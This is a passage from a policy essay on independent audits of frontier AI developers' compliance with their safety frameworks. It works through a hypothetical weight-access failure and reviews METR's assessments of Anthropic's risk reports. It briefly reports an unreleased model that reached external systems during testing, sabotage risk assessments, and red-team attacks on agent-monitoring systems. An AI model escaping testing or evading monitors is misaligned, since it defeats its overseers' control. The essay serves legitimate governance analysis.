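The third row is the difficult one. The public version omits the software fault, so some readers will get a milder impression than the board did. Disclosing the omission helps but doesn't entirely solve this problem. A clever thief might also work out the fault from the 3 failures. Hiding the failures too would make that harder, but the public would then learn nothing useful.

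Once the company has fixed the software, the old shortcut is of little use to a thief, so the redacted passage can be published. The Illinois Act doesn't expressly require a company to restore a passage when the danger has passed. A contract could set a date for restoring it, with a short extension if the fix is late.

A company can also mislead people without stating anything false. The hypothetical developer might announce, "Independent reviewers examined our weight security and reported no evidence of theft." This would be true but misleading, because the reviewer never looked for theft. The Illinois ban on materially misleading statements about compliance might cover this claim, but letting the reviewer approve any public claim about its work would be simpler.

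### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Companies usually justify keeping findings private by saying that people will be more open with the reviewer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) makes this argument about developers that are reluctant to reveal weak internal processes, but it relies on Homewood and colleagues, who suggest the effect without offering evidence. The argument is plausible for managers, whose reputations suffer when a bad result becomes public. An engineer probably worries more about the boss finding out who talked, and a reviewer can prevent that while still publishing the result.

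Security is a good reason to withhold particular details, but rarely a whole result. Companies already publish a fair amount about their internal arrangements. For example, the 2026 paper notes that OpenAI has described how it monitors its models internally and which teams handle problems. The paper recommends giving high-level summaries to the public and more sensitive information to regulators and trusted third parties.

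The legal worries are more serious. Cooley warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. Homewood and colleagues add that a review could help prove negligence if it showed that the company knew about a danger and didn't respond properly. Private citizens can't sue under the Illinois Act, but it leaves other laws in place, so someone harmed by a stolen model might use a published audit in a claim under one of those.

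Some of this exposure is deserved. A company that learns about the missing approvals and fixes the software has a much better defence than one that does nothing about the report. But companies may commission narrower reviews to avoid learning anything awkward. They can easily do that in a voluntary system, while in Illinois the law sets the scope.

Even a private report carries legal risk, since a court may order the company or the reviewer to produce it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends agreeing on a procedure for such orders in advance. The reviewer would tell the company about the order, unless the law forbids that, and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential.

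Publication pressures a company to fix what the reviewer found. Customers can ask about a public failure, and journalists can check whether the company kept its promise to fix it. The PCAOB already uses the threat of publication in this way. There is less reason to expect publicity alone to work, since both the PCAOB and the regulator in Gujarat could also impose penalties. DLA Piper considers it an open question how far the published Illinois audits will affect businesses that build on the audited models.

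Before the Illinois bill became law, the law firm Akerman described the bill's approach as "buyer beware", leaving the public and others to judge for themselves. They can do that only if they have useful information. A company that publishes only its own summary can list the rules it followed and omit any it broke.

Other developers can also learn from a published failure. If they knew that the access software accepted a single approval, they could test their own software the same day. The public version omits this detail, so the company would have to share it in confidence, perhaps through an industry body. Homewood and colleagues suggest giving summaries to such bodies for this purpose, and in this case the summary would need to include the software fault.

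The arguments for secrecy justify withholding a few details for a limited time, but not hiding whether the company kept its promises. Publication does the most good when the review would otherwise have no outside audience, as under the White House accord.

### When a law firm leads the review

A company worried about lawsuits may ask a law firm to lead the review. Homewood and colleagues note that in many jurisdictions attorney-client privilege can protect the review's sensitive communications and findings. Privilege generally lets a client refuse to disclose confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. If the lawyers hire an evaluation organisation to help them give that advice, privilege may also cover some of the organisation's work.

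The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a court could still order the company to produce the access log. The company may also lose the privilege by showing the lawyers' report to outsiders, or by telling the public that its lawyers have cleared the company. A privileged review can therefore help a company find and fix problems privately, but is a poor way to reassure anyone else.

A law firm that advises the company owes it loyalty, which makes it harder for the firm to be an independent reviewer. If the company wants outsiders to believe the result, it should hire separate firms for legal advice and the review.

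In Illinois, privilege can't keep the required audit secret, because the company has to publish a redacted version. Cooley still advises companies to consider what role privilege should play. A company could, for example, have a separate legal review before the audit. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the duty begins, and a law firm could run it. If the trial finds the shortcut in 2027, the company can fix the software before the first required audit. It must not add missing approvals to old records, because that would falsify the evidence that a rule was broken.

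### Who writes the summary, and who can cut it

The reviewer should write the summary, because the company has too much interest in making it flattering. Homewood and colleagues point out that reviewers in finance often write such summaries. The Illinois Act requires the company to publish the summary but doesn't specify who writes it, and the lead auditor's signature certifies only the results of the audit. A company could therefore publish a careful audit with a flattering summary that it wrote itself.

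If the company insists on writing the summary itself, the reviewer should at least confirm publicly that it is fair. The summary should include the scope of the review, the failures, and any important reservations. Brundage and colleagues also want reports to explain the reasoning behind each conclusion. A one-page summary can't fit all of that reasoning, but it can state the level of assurance.

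The company still needs to see the draft to correct mistakes and identify secrets. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests letting the company check the facts, publish a response to any remaining disputes, and later report on its fixes. Redactions should not hide a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The paper also mentions exit clauses that could let a company withdraw before publication. Such a clause would undo much of the benefit of a review, since companies would be most tempted to use it when the findings were bad. If a contract includes one, the reviewer should be free to announce that the company has used it.

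AI companies and reviewers have already argued over what reviewers may publish. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over publication (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets. Another person told Reuters that those secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risks, which leads to arguments and redactions.

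Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators publish until at least October 5, and that Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have moved on by October 8. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish. It keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, it usually removes confidential details, and reviewers can disclose when it has made large cuts.

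Anthropic's approach gives the company the most control over the reviewers least able to resist it. A new firm has no reputation in the field to protect it and may badly want a second contract. An approval right that ends after a fixed period, or covers only listed kinds of secrets, would deal with beginners' mistakes without giving the company a veto.

Apollo Research's November agreement with OpenAI is more precise. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo will publish two reports describing its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, even when that information is evidence for a conclusion, but it can't request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

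The agreement is stricter about what employees say. Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In the weights case, a reviewer under these terms could still publish the engineers' account of late approvals, because the times in the access log support it. If the log didn't record times and the company refused to confirm the account, the reviewer could publish only that the company refused and how this limited the conclusions.

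## How findings should change development and deployment

The hypothetical developer could publish every detail of its missing approvals and still keep granting access to its model weights in the same way. For the review to reduce risk, someone has to fix the fault, someone else has to check the fix, and the company has to decide what to hold back in the meantime.

### From draft finding to closure

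Suppose the reviewer sends its draft finding on January 15. The company plans to release a new model 30 days later, on February 14. Changing the access software takes 45 days, until March 1. The finding could go through these steps:

1. **January 15:** The reviewer sends the draft finding and its evidence, including the 3 grants with no second approver.
2. **January 22:** The company replies on the facts. If it can produce a genuine second approval from another system, the reviewer corrects the count to 2 of 59.
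3. **January 25:** The reviewer rates the severity on a scale that both sides agreed before the review.
4. **January 27:** The company makes one person responsible for the repair and sets March 1 as the deadline.
5. **February 3:** A committee of the board reads the finding and the repair plan, and decides whether the release can go ahead.
6. **March 1 to 3:** The reviewer retests the software.
7. **March 19:** The reviewer checks the grants made since the repair and closes the finding, or keeps it open if the fault has returned.

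The company's reply should correct mistakes, but it can easily turn into a negotiation over wording. The reviewer can discourage this by keeping the first draft and listing in the final report every change the company asked for. The two sides also need a way to settle disagreements. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors cover dispute resolution and disclosure periods.

According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix findings before publication. A delay is reasonable in the weights case, since a thief could use the shortcut until March 1. But the waiting period needs a fixed end, or the company could postpone publication indefinitely by never finishing the repair.

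If the reviewer retests with 59 new grants and finds them all in order, that rules out only failure rates of 5% or more, and the original estimate was 5.1%. If the true rate had been 1.1%, the bottom of the original range, an unrepaired system would pass this retest about half the time. The reviewer should therefore also test the software directly by submitting requests with only one approval, including at night and through any emergency route, and confirming that the software refuses them. At 1,200 grants a year, 59 new ones take about 18 days to accumulate, so closure comes on March 19.

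New software doesn't change access that people already have, so the company also has to find every past grant with only one approver, cancel the access or approve it properly, and check whether anyone copied the weights. If access expired automatically, there would be fewer old grants to check. Anthropic (2026) lists temporary access and multi-party authorisation among the protections for model weights that it planned in 2024.

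The severity rating determines how fast all this happens. A simple scale could have three levels:

| Rating | When it applies | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Severe harm could occur before the repair is ready | Stops the affected activity at once and tells the board that day |
| Major | A key commitment failed repeatedly, or a control doesn't work as designed | Adds temporary protection within a week and holds back the actions it listed in advance |
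| Minor | A single lapse with little effect, or poor record-keeping | Repairs it by an agreed date without delaying anything |

The missing approvals are a major finding because the software accepts requests it should refuse. Evidence that someone had copied the weights would make the finding critical.

### Three rules for delaying a release

Homewood and colleagues compare three ways to respond to a breach. The company can delay nothing, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in every area. These actions could include training a model, using it internally, turning on a new capability, releasing it to the public, or publishing its weights.

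Under the paper's minimalist option, the company delays nothing. This keeps the release schedule intact, which may make a company more willing to try a first review, but it puts little pressure on the company to fix problems and gives outsiders no extra assurance.

Delaying a release until the company complies in every area creates the most pressure, but it is too strict for a large framework. If a review covers 40 commitments and the company has an independent 95% chance of keeping each one, it has only about a 13% chance of keeping all 40. An out-of-date organisation chart could then delay a release just as a broken safeguard would. Even the paper's comprehensive option only requires compliance in key areas.

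The rule based on key areas is the best of the three, but the paper leaves a large gap in it, because the company could decide where it is noncompliant by choosing which findings it agrees with. A manager facing a delayed release has an obvious reason to disagree with a finding. The company should be able to challenge findings, but someone outside the release team should settle each challenge, and the release should stay delayed until they do.

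### What to settle before the review

Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company define beforehand which actions it will delay and which areas can trigger a delay. If the list of actions contains only "public release", the company can avoid a delay by calling the launch a limited preview or by letting only its own staff use the model. Copying the definition of "deploy" from the Illinois Act would allow the same workarounds, because that definition covers neither internal use nor access given to outsiders mainly for research.

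The paper's example of a key area is the process for deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. A company could reasonably add the security of its weights, the tests it requires before release, and its response to incidents. It should keep the list short, because each addition is another possible reason for delay, and managers will start looking for ways around the list.

The action a company takes should also depend on where the review found a failure. If the company didn't test a model properly for biological risk, that is a good reason to hold back its release, since nobody knows what users could do with it. If the model's weights are poorly secured, that is a better reason to restrict who can access them than to hold back the release.

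Somebody also has to decide whether the company has met the conditions. The reviewer is the best judge of whether the repair works, but it shouldn't decide whether to release the model, because it would be taking over a management decision and would have to review the consequences of its own choice the next year. It would be better for the reviewer to confirm or refuse to confirm the repair, and for independent directors to make any exception in writing. The committees that the accord's signers aim to convene by January 31, as Stan reported, could make these exceptions.

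A security update that protects users shouldn't have to wait for an unrelated repair. But any exception like this should expire on a set date, and the reviewer should be free to report it.

Finally, the rule has to cover late retests. Under the federal testing proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology analysed, developers could release a model if the government missed its deadline. A company that copied this default would gain from slowing the reviewer down. The delay should continue until the retest is complete, provided the reviewer has promised to do it within a few days.

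### The weights case with a release in 30 days

The three rules would give the hypothetical developer quite different release dates:

| Rule | Earliest release | What happens to the access fault |
|---|---|---|
| Delay nothing | February 14 | The repair is due 15 days after the release, and nothing happens if it is late |
| Key areas, including weights access | March 3, after the retest | The company has a strong reason to finish on time |
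| Key areas, excluding weights access | February 14 | The same as delaying nothing |
| Every area | When the company has repaired everything the review found | This repair may wait for others that have nothing to do with it |

The delay protects the weights less than it may seem. Between January 15 and March 1, staff will make about 148 access grants. At the estimated failure rate, 7 or 8 of those will lack a second approver, with a plausible range of 2 to 21. Releasing the model in March instead of February doesn't change those numbers, because the fault concerns staff access and customers normally never receive the weights. If this were an open-weight release, in which anyone can download the model, protecting its weights would soon be pointless, but the company's other models would still need the repair.

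Temporary protections would help much more. From January 22, the company could have a security officer check every request by hand before access begins, and keep a second approver on call at night. Staff grant access only three or four times a day, so this would take little work. The company could also limit access to the new model's weights to a short list of named people until March 1.

By February 11 the reviewer would have about 66 grants to check and could check them all. It could also submit a request at 3 a.m. with one approval and see whether the officer stops it. If the temporary check works, the board committee could let the release go ahead on February 14, with the permanent repair still due on March 1. If the check doesn't work, the release should wait.

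This is stricter than not delaying the release and less disruptive than waiting for the new software. It requires the company to say beforehand that temporary protection can satisfy the rule and that only the reviewer can confirm the protection works. Otherwise the company could invent a temporary measure in the week before the release and approve it itself.

### How companies get around the rules

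Any rule that can delay a release gives people a reason to suppress findings. Suppose a developer has $500 million in annual revenue and expects its new model to add 10%. Waiting 17 days, from February 14 to March 3, would cost it about $2.3 million in sales. The most capable developers have far higher revenue and would lose proportionally more.

The most likely result is hurried, superficial repairs, which Homewood and colleagues warn about under both rules that involve a delay. The developer's engineers could add a second approval box in an afternoon. Every grant would then have two approvals, but one person might be able to fill both boxes, or a manager might approve every request without reading it. The retest should therefore include an attempt to approve a request twice from the same person's accounts. It should also look at how long approvers take, because a second approver who accepts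 each request within four seconds isn't checking much.

A company can also press the reviewer to soften the rating. If only a "major" finding delays a release, a downgrade to "minor" saves the company $2.3 million in this example, more than some reviews cost. The reviewer may agree in the hope of being hired again next year. Ratings are harder to bargain down if the agreed scale includes examples written before the review. If it lists "software accepts a request it should refuse" as major, the reviewer can point to that entry. The report should also explain any rating changed after the company saw the draft.

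Third, a company can change the commitment. Anthropic once had to evaluate its models every 3 months. In 2024 it reviewed its own compliance and found that its latest evaluations were 3 days late. Its new policy clarified how to measure the interval and extended it to 6 months. Anthropic explained that the extra days had produced better evaluations and that a longer interval would avoid rushed work. It also judged that the lapse had posed minimal risk.

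That may well have been the right change. But the weights developer could also change its rule to allow a single approver at night, and next year's reviewers would find nothing wrong. Reviewers should therefore report whether the company resolved each finding by fixing the problem or by changing the rule, and refer those resolved by a rule change to an adequacy reviewer.

### When to review

A company can commission reviews when it chooses (which Homewood and colleagues call ad hoc), at fixed intervals, or after particular events. Ad hoc reviews let a company pick a quiet period, but they also let it pick a time when it expects to do well, and outsiders can't count on another review.

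Annual reviews are easier to rely on, and both the "more ambitious" and "comprehensive" options use them. Their main drawback is how much can change in a year. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on May 22, 2025, and five more models by February 10, 2026 (Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6). All seven releases could fall between two annual reviews. A new release came about every seven weeks on average, so one will usually happen during a repair that takes 45 days.

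The rules also change quickly. Anthropic released five new versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, going from version 2.2 to version 3.4. A reviewer covering calendar year 2026 would have to check each action against whichever of at least six versions was in force that day.

Staff also know roughly when an annual review is coming, so they may follow the two-approver rule carefully in the weeks around it and relax afterwards. Drawing the sample from the whole year, as the reviewer did here, largely solves this problem for records, but not for interviews and walkthroughs.

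An event-based review starts when a specified event occurs, such as a planned release or a serious incident. If staff behave better when they expect a review, they will do so when it matters most. But a company with seven releases would be under review almost constantly if each one required a full review, and a company without a release or an incident could go a long time without one. Short checks of the key areas are more realistic. Before a release, the reviewer could confirm that the required tests took place, that nobody had bypassed the safeguards, and that no major finding was still open. A new access system or a model that crosses a capability threshold would also be a good trigger.

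Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a risk report, its own assessment of the dangers of its models, every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed publicly. A company could likewise schedule compliance checks both at regular intervals and in response to specific events.

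### What a continuous check would add

If about 61 of the 1,200 grants lacked a second approver, a new lapse occurred roughly every six days. A reviewer who arrives at the end of the year finds the typical lapse six months after it happened. A program that checked each grant as it was made would probably have caught the first lapse within a week or two, and the company could have repaired the software before most of the others occurred.

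Counting approvals takes very few resources, unlike monitoring what AI models do. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A company would therefore need a much better reason to refuse to count approvals than to refuse to monitor its models.

The company would normally run the program, so the reviewer has to test it. The reviewer could submit a faulty request without warning and see whether the alarm goes off and who responds. The alarm should also reach someone outside the team that grants access, because that team might switch it off. Continuous monitoring by the auditor itself, which Brundage and colleagues include in AAL-3, would cost far more.

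A program can't judge the quality of an approval or a test, so the most sensible combination is continuous checks for anything a computer can count, short checks before major releases, and a full review every year.

### What companies have promised to do about findings

Anthropic's current policy commits it to commission a third-party review about once a year of whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The clause attaches no consequence to a bad result, such as a required repair, a deadline or a delay.

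Anthropic has promised a clearer procedure for possible noncompliance reported by its own staff than for noncompliance an outside reviewer has proved. When an employee makes a report, Anthropic will investigate promptly, take proportionate corrective action if the report is correct, and update the board every quarter. If the problem is a material safety risk, it will notify the board promptly. Extending these steps to the outside reviewer's findings would be an easy improvement.

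Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, decide whether to release a model. They share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The board and the trust have to approve the risk report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks.

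Outside reviews of the risk reports can also come too late to affect the decision. Anthropic gives reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It will try to have the outside review finished before the board sees the report, and may require this later. Until then, a reviewer could publish a serious objection a month after the executives approved the plan.

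Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic now commits to delay training or deployment only in certain circumstances, for instance when it has clear evidence of a significant lead over its competitors. It argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. That is a serious argument against an open-ended pause, but a weak one against waiting two weeks to repair an approval system.

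Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high until further safeguards reduce that risk enough. Its *Preparedness Framework* has a similar rule for models that reach the "High" threshold, and the rule applies to development as well for models that reach "Critical". Under these rules, the missing approvals would stop a release only if OpenAI concluded that they made the remaining risk too high. According to OpenAI (2025), the board's Safety and Security Committee also has authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved.

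In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards and rewrote its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It did so after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal testing. The pause suited the problem, because a model that can escape from testing is dangerous before anyone releases it. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and would need stronger safeguards. The August pause shows that OpenAI will hold up important work after an incident, but it is weak evidence of what the company would do about a reviewer's finding when nothing had yet gone wrong.

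### What Illinois can enforce

The Act passed by the Illinois General Assembly doesn't make a release depend on the result of an audit or require the developer to adopt the auditor's recommendations, so a developer could release a model the day after receiving a bad report.

The Act does set one condition for operating. From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement covers details such as the company's addresses, owners and contacts, so a developer with poor safety practices could complete it truthfully. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

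By the time of each new release, a developer must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and the steps it took to follow its framework. The report doesn't have to show a good result. But a developer that knew about the missing approvals but wrote that it had fully followed its access rules would risk breaking the Act's ban on misleading statements.

The strongest provision fines a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, the same as for a missing audit. Those maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, and 0.002% and 0.006% for one with $50 billion. Even the smallest company covered by the audit duty would lose less from the first fine than from the 17-day delay in the example above.

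The total could be larger, because the Act doesn't explain how to count violations. If the 3 missing approvals counted as one violation, the maximum would be $1 million. If each counted separately, it would be $7 million, or $181 million for all 61 estimated lapses. No court has decided this, and a company would argue for the lowest figure.

A company can use the same provision to make its own release rule enforceable. If its framework promises not to release a model while a major finding is open, breaking that promise will violate state law starting in 2028. But the Act doesn't require such a promise, and the prospect of a fine is a reason not to make one.

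A company that makes the promise can later withdraw it. The Act gives developers 30 days to publish a changed framework and the reason for the change, so a developer could delete the rule on February 13, release its model on February 14 and publish the change and the reason in March. A framework can prevent this by stating that any change weakening the release rule takes effect only after 90 days' public notice and never applies to findings already open.

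## Judging a finished review: lessons from published cases

Most people who rely on a review never see the evidence behind it, so they have to judge the work from the report. They can use these questions to catch most of the ways a report can mislead. The second column applies the questions to the hypothetical developer's 1,200 grants of access to its model weights.

| Question | A worrying answer |
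|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewer, who paid, and who could dismiss it? | The head of security, who is responsible for the two-approver rule |
| What did the reviewer check, and against which version of the rules? | "Weight security", with no mention of the two-approver rule or the period under review |
| What did the reviewer see, and what did the company refuse to show? | The report lists the documents it used but no refusals, not even to say there were none |
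| Who drew the sample, and from what list? | The security team sent 59 completed forms |
| What did the company cut or change before publication? | The number of failures is missing, and the report doesn't explain why |
| What has happened since? | The company "accepted the recommendation", but nobody has retested the software |

It makes sense to start with the scope, because good answers to the other questions can't make up for reviewing the wrong thing. A missing answer is a reason to write to the reviewer, though it doesn't prove that the work was poor.

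### No published compliance review of a frontier developer

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an outside review of whether a frontier developer followed its safety framework. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had both promised yearly reviews, so each should have had at least one by now.

Anthropic has not promised to publish its yearly compliance review, although its policy calls for public outside reviews of its risk reports. A compliance review could therefore exist without outsiders knowing. On July 1, Anthropic's web page on the policy mentioned no compliance review.

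G42 announced "annual external reviews to ensure compliance", along with internal audits and a transparency report. It has published a *Responsible AI Transparency Report* on its governing bodies, risk assessments and incident reporting, but this report is the company's own account.

Other developers have mostly promised less. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic for its commitments to third-party audits, but criticises company frameworks for sometimes lacking independent ones. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), seven of twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. An outside reviewer at one of those seven might have no earlier checks to build on.

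Homewood and colleagues note that Anthropic is certified under ISO 27001, an information security standard, and that OpenAI has committed to third-party audits of its security controls. Outside security checks like these might well cover who can access the model weights, but they wouldn't show whether the company ran the dangerous-capability tests in its framework.

The most detailed public findings about a developer's compliance seem to come from the developer itself. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in 2024, it reported four lapses, including the evaluations that were 3 days late:

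- It replaced the tasks in its test of model autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- It left basic techniques out of some tests, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one domain, it did not design its tests to establish the "6x scaling buffer" that the policy mentioned, a margin for further growth in its models.

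The missing techniques look like the most serious of the four lapses, because a model tested without them can appear less capable than it is. An accounting firm would easily have found the 3-day delay but could have missed the missing techniques. Anthropic concluded that all four posed minimal risk. That may be right, but an outside reviewer would have made the conclusion more credible.

Anyone who reviews Anthropic will also have to watch for changes in the wording of its rules. On May 14, 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic amended a footnote to its ASL-3 Security Standard, which sets the protection it requires for models above certain capability thresholds. The standard already did not require protection against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." The amendment extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic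 called the revision minor, but a weakness that a sophisticated insider could exploit might have counted as a breach of the standard on May 13 and not on May 15. A report therefore has to state which version the reviewer used.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's list of publications includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

| Published | Risk under review | What METR worked from |
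|---|---|---|
| October 28, 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, and other material from Anthropic |
| March 12, 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Two versions of the report, and other material from Anthropic |
| May 8, 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | The February risk report and non-public material |
| October 20, 2026 | Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Anthropic's internal risk report only |
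| November 5, 2026 | Automated research by the models of July 15 | The private risk report and extensive non-public data |

All five reviews mainly test whether an argument is sound. Anthropic makes a case about a risk, and METR judges whether the evidence supports it. In its policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers to address whether the information is adequate and the analysis rigorous, along with any disagreements and ways to reduce risk. It doesn't ask them to assess whether it followed the policy.

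Suppose the hypothetical developer argued in a risk report that theft of its weights was unlikely because every grant of access needed two approvers. A reviewer testing the argument would ask whether two approvers are enough to make theft unlikely. A compliance reviewer would check the 59 grants and find that 3 of them, about 5%, had only one approver. The safeguard would have failed in those cases even if the argument was sound.

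In the first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. "Sabotage" here means autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR had read the passages withheld from the public, so its agreement is stronger evidence than that of an outsider who had read only the public version.

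The May 2026 review is the most instructive because METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not the survey offered in support of it. Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey about how people used them. METR (2026) thought the survey proved little because it was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

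METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. The headline "METR agrees risk is very low" would have been accurate, but would have hidden that Anthropic had not adequately supported that conclusion.

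Finding the miscounted answer was the part of METR's May review closest to a compliance reviewer's ordinary work, because it required comparing a summary with the answers behind it. In a small survey, one answer can noticeably change a percentage.

### Changes made after the reviewer's first reading

METR expected Anthropic to revise its public report after the May review, so it published two versions of the review. One assessed the report METR had originally received, and the other took the expected changes into account. METR recommended that people read the original version. Publishing only the updated version would have made Anthropic's first attempt look better than it was.

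METR had done much the same in March. It reviewed a version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report dated February 11 and another it received on March 3, and published both reviews. In the second, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but thought further analysis would improve some parts. Readers can compare the two reviews to see what Anthropic changed. For the weights case, a compliance report could likewise show the draft count next to the final one and explain any difference.

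In October 2025, METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments for gpt-oss, an open-weight model, together with what OpenAI did about them. Reporting what a company did is more useful than reporting its promise to "consider" the advice, although it isn't a retest.

### When fewer redactions mean less access

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's October review as relatively lightweight. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it, but removed nothing. METR made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments and kept its conclusions.

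In November METR also published its wider study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had seen far more this time, and it reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

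Fewer redactions don't necessarily make a review better. The October review had none partly because METR had seen only one document, so it had less confidential information to repeat. The November study is probably better informed, but readers have to take much more of it on trust. METR's table at least shows readers which conclusions depend on hidden evidence. METR also disclosed that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it, so another expert who saw the same material might have reached a different conclusion.

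Anthropic's veto over the October review raises the question of whether the company followed its own policy. Under that policy, an outside reviewer in a full external review must protect confidential information but is otherwise free to publish, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct. A veto is hard to reconcile with that freedom. It may not have broken the policy, though, because Anthropic only has to hold a full review in certain circumstances. Anthropic had also engaged the October reviewers before it announced METR's better terms, and the reviewers expect different terms for future work. A compliance reviewer could determine whether the veto broke the policy by reading the contract.

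### The figure of 1.97

A full external review is compulsory when a risk report has significant redactions and covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross that threshold is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because of the automation.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

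The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. If this is the same doubling that makes a full review compulsory, that difference would decide whether Anthropic had to hold one. The policy also leaves the decision to Anthropic, since a model counts as "highly capable" only if the company concludes that it is.

METR challenged Anthropic's judgement, finding it plausible that the models had crossed their early warning threshold. A compliance reviewer would look at how Anthropic reached that judgement, including who made the estimate, who saw it and when, and whether anybody objected. If a manager had asked by email for a figure below 2, that would matter more than the estimate's precision.

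### Who asked for the reviews

Anthropic arranged METR's reviews and controlled the terms. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Since April 29, 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers for risk reports and to request a review itself. The first two METR reviews came before that change.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not used its power to request a review of the August report, and he thinks it should at least do so next time. That seems right, since managers would find it harder to narrow a review the trust had requested. The August report contains one further review, a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment". A model's comments on its developer's report may catch errors, but they shouldn't count as independent.

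METR has also tested whether some safeguards work. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. These tests are closer to a compliance review than the reviews of risk reports are, because they check how a control performs under attack. To reach a compliance finding, a reviewer would also have to identify a promise that the company had broken because of the vulnerability.

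### What a review of Anthropic could check

Anthropic's policy contains quite a few promises that a reviewer could test with little argument. These are some of them:

| Promise | Evidence | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a risk report every 3 to 6 months | Publication dates | Yes |
| Disclose every redaction in the public version | Both versions of the report | No |
| Share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees | The distribution list | No |
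| Update the board every quarter on reports of noncompliance | Board papers | No |
| Publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds | The dates of the finding and of publication | Only the second date |
| Keep to the safeguards in the last risk report, or report changes | System records and tests | No |

The first four would take a competent auditor a few days. The fifth is harder than it looks, because the 30 days start when Anthropic makes a determination, and staff may have suspected the problem for weeks before then. The reviewer should therefore ask both when the first evidence appeared and when the company recorded its conclusion.

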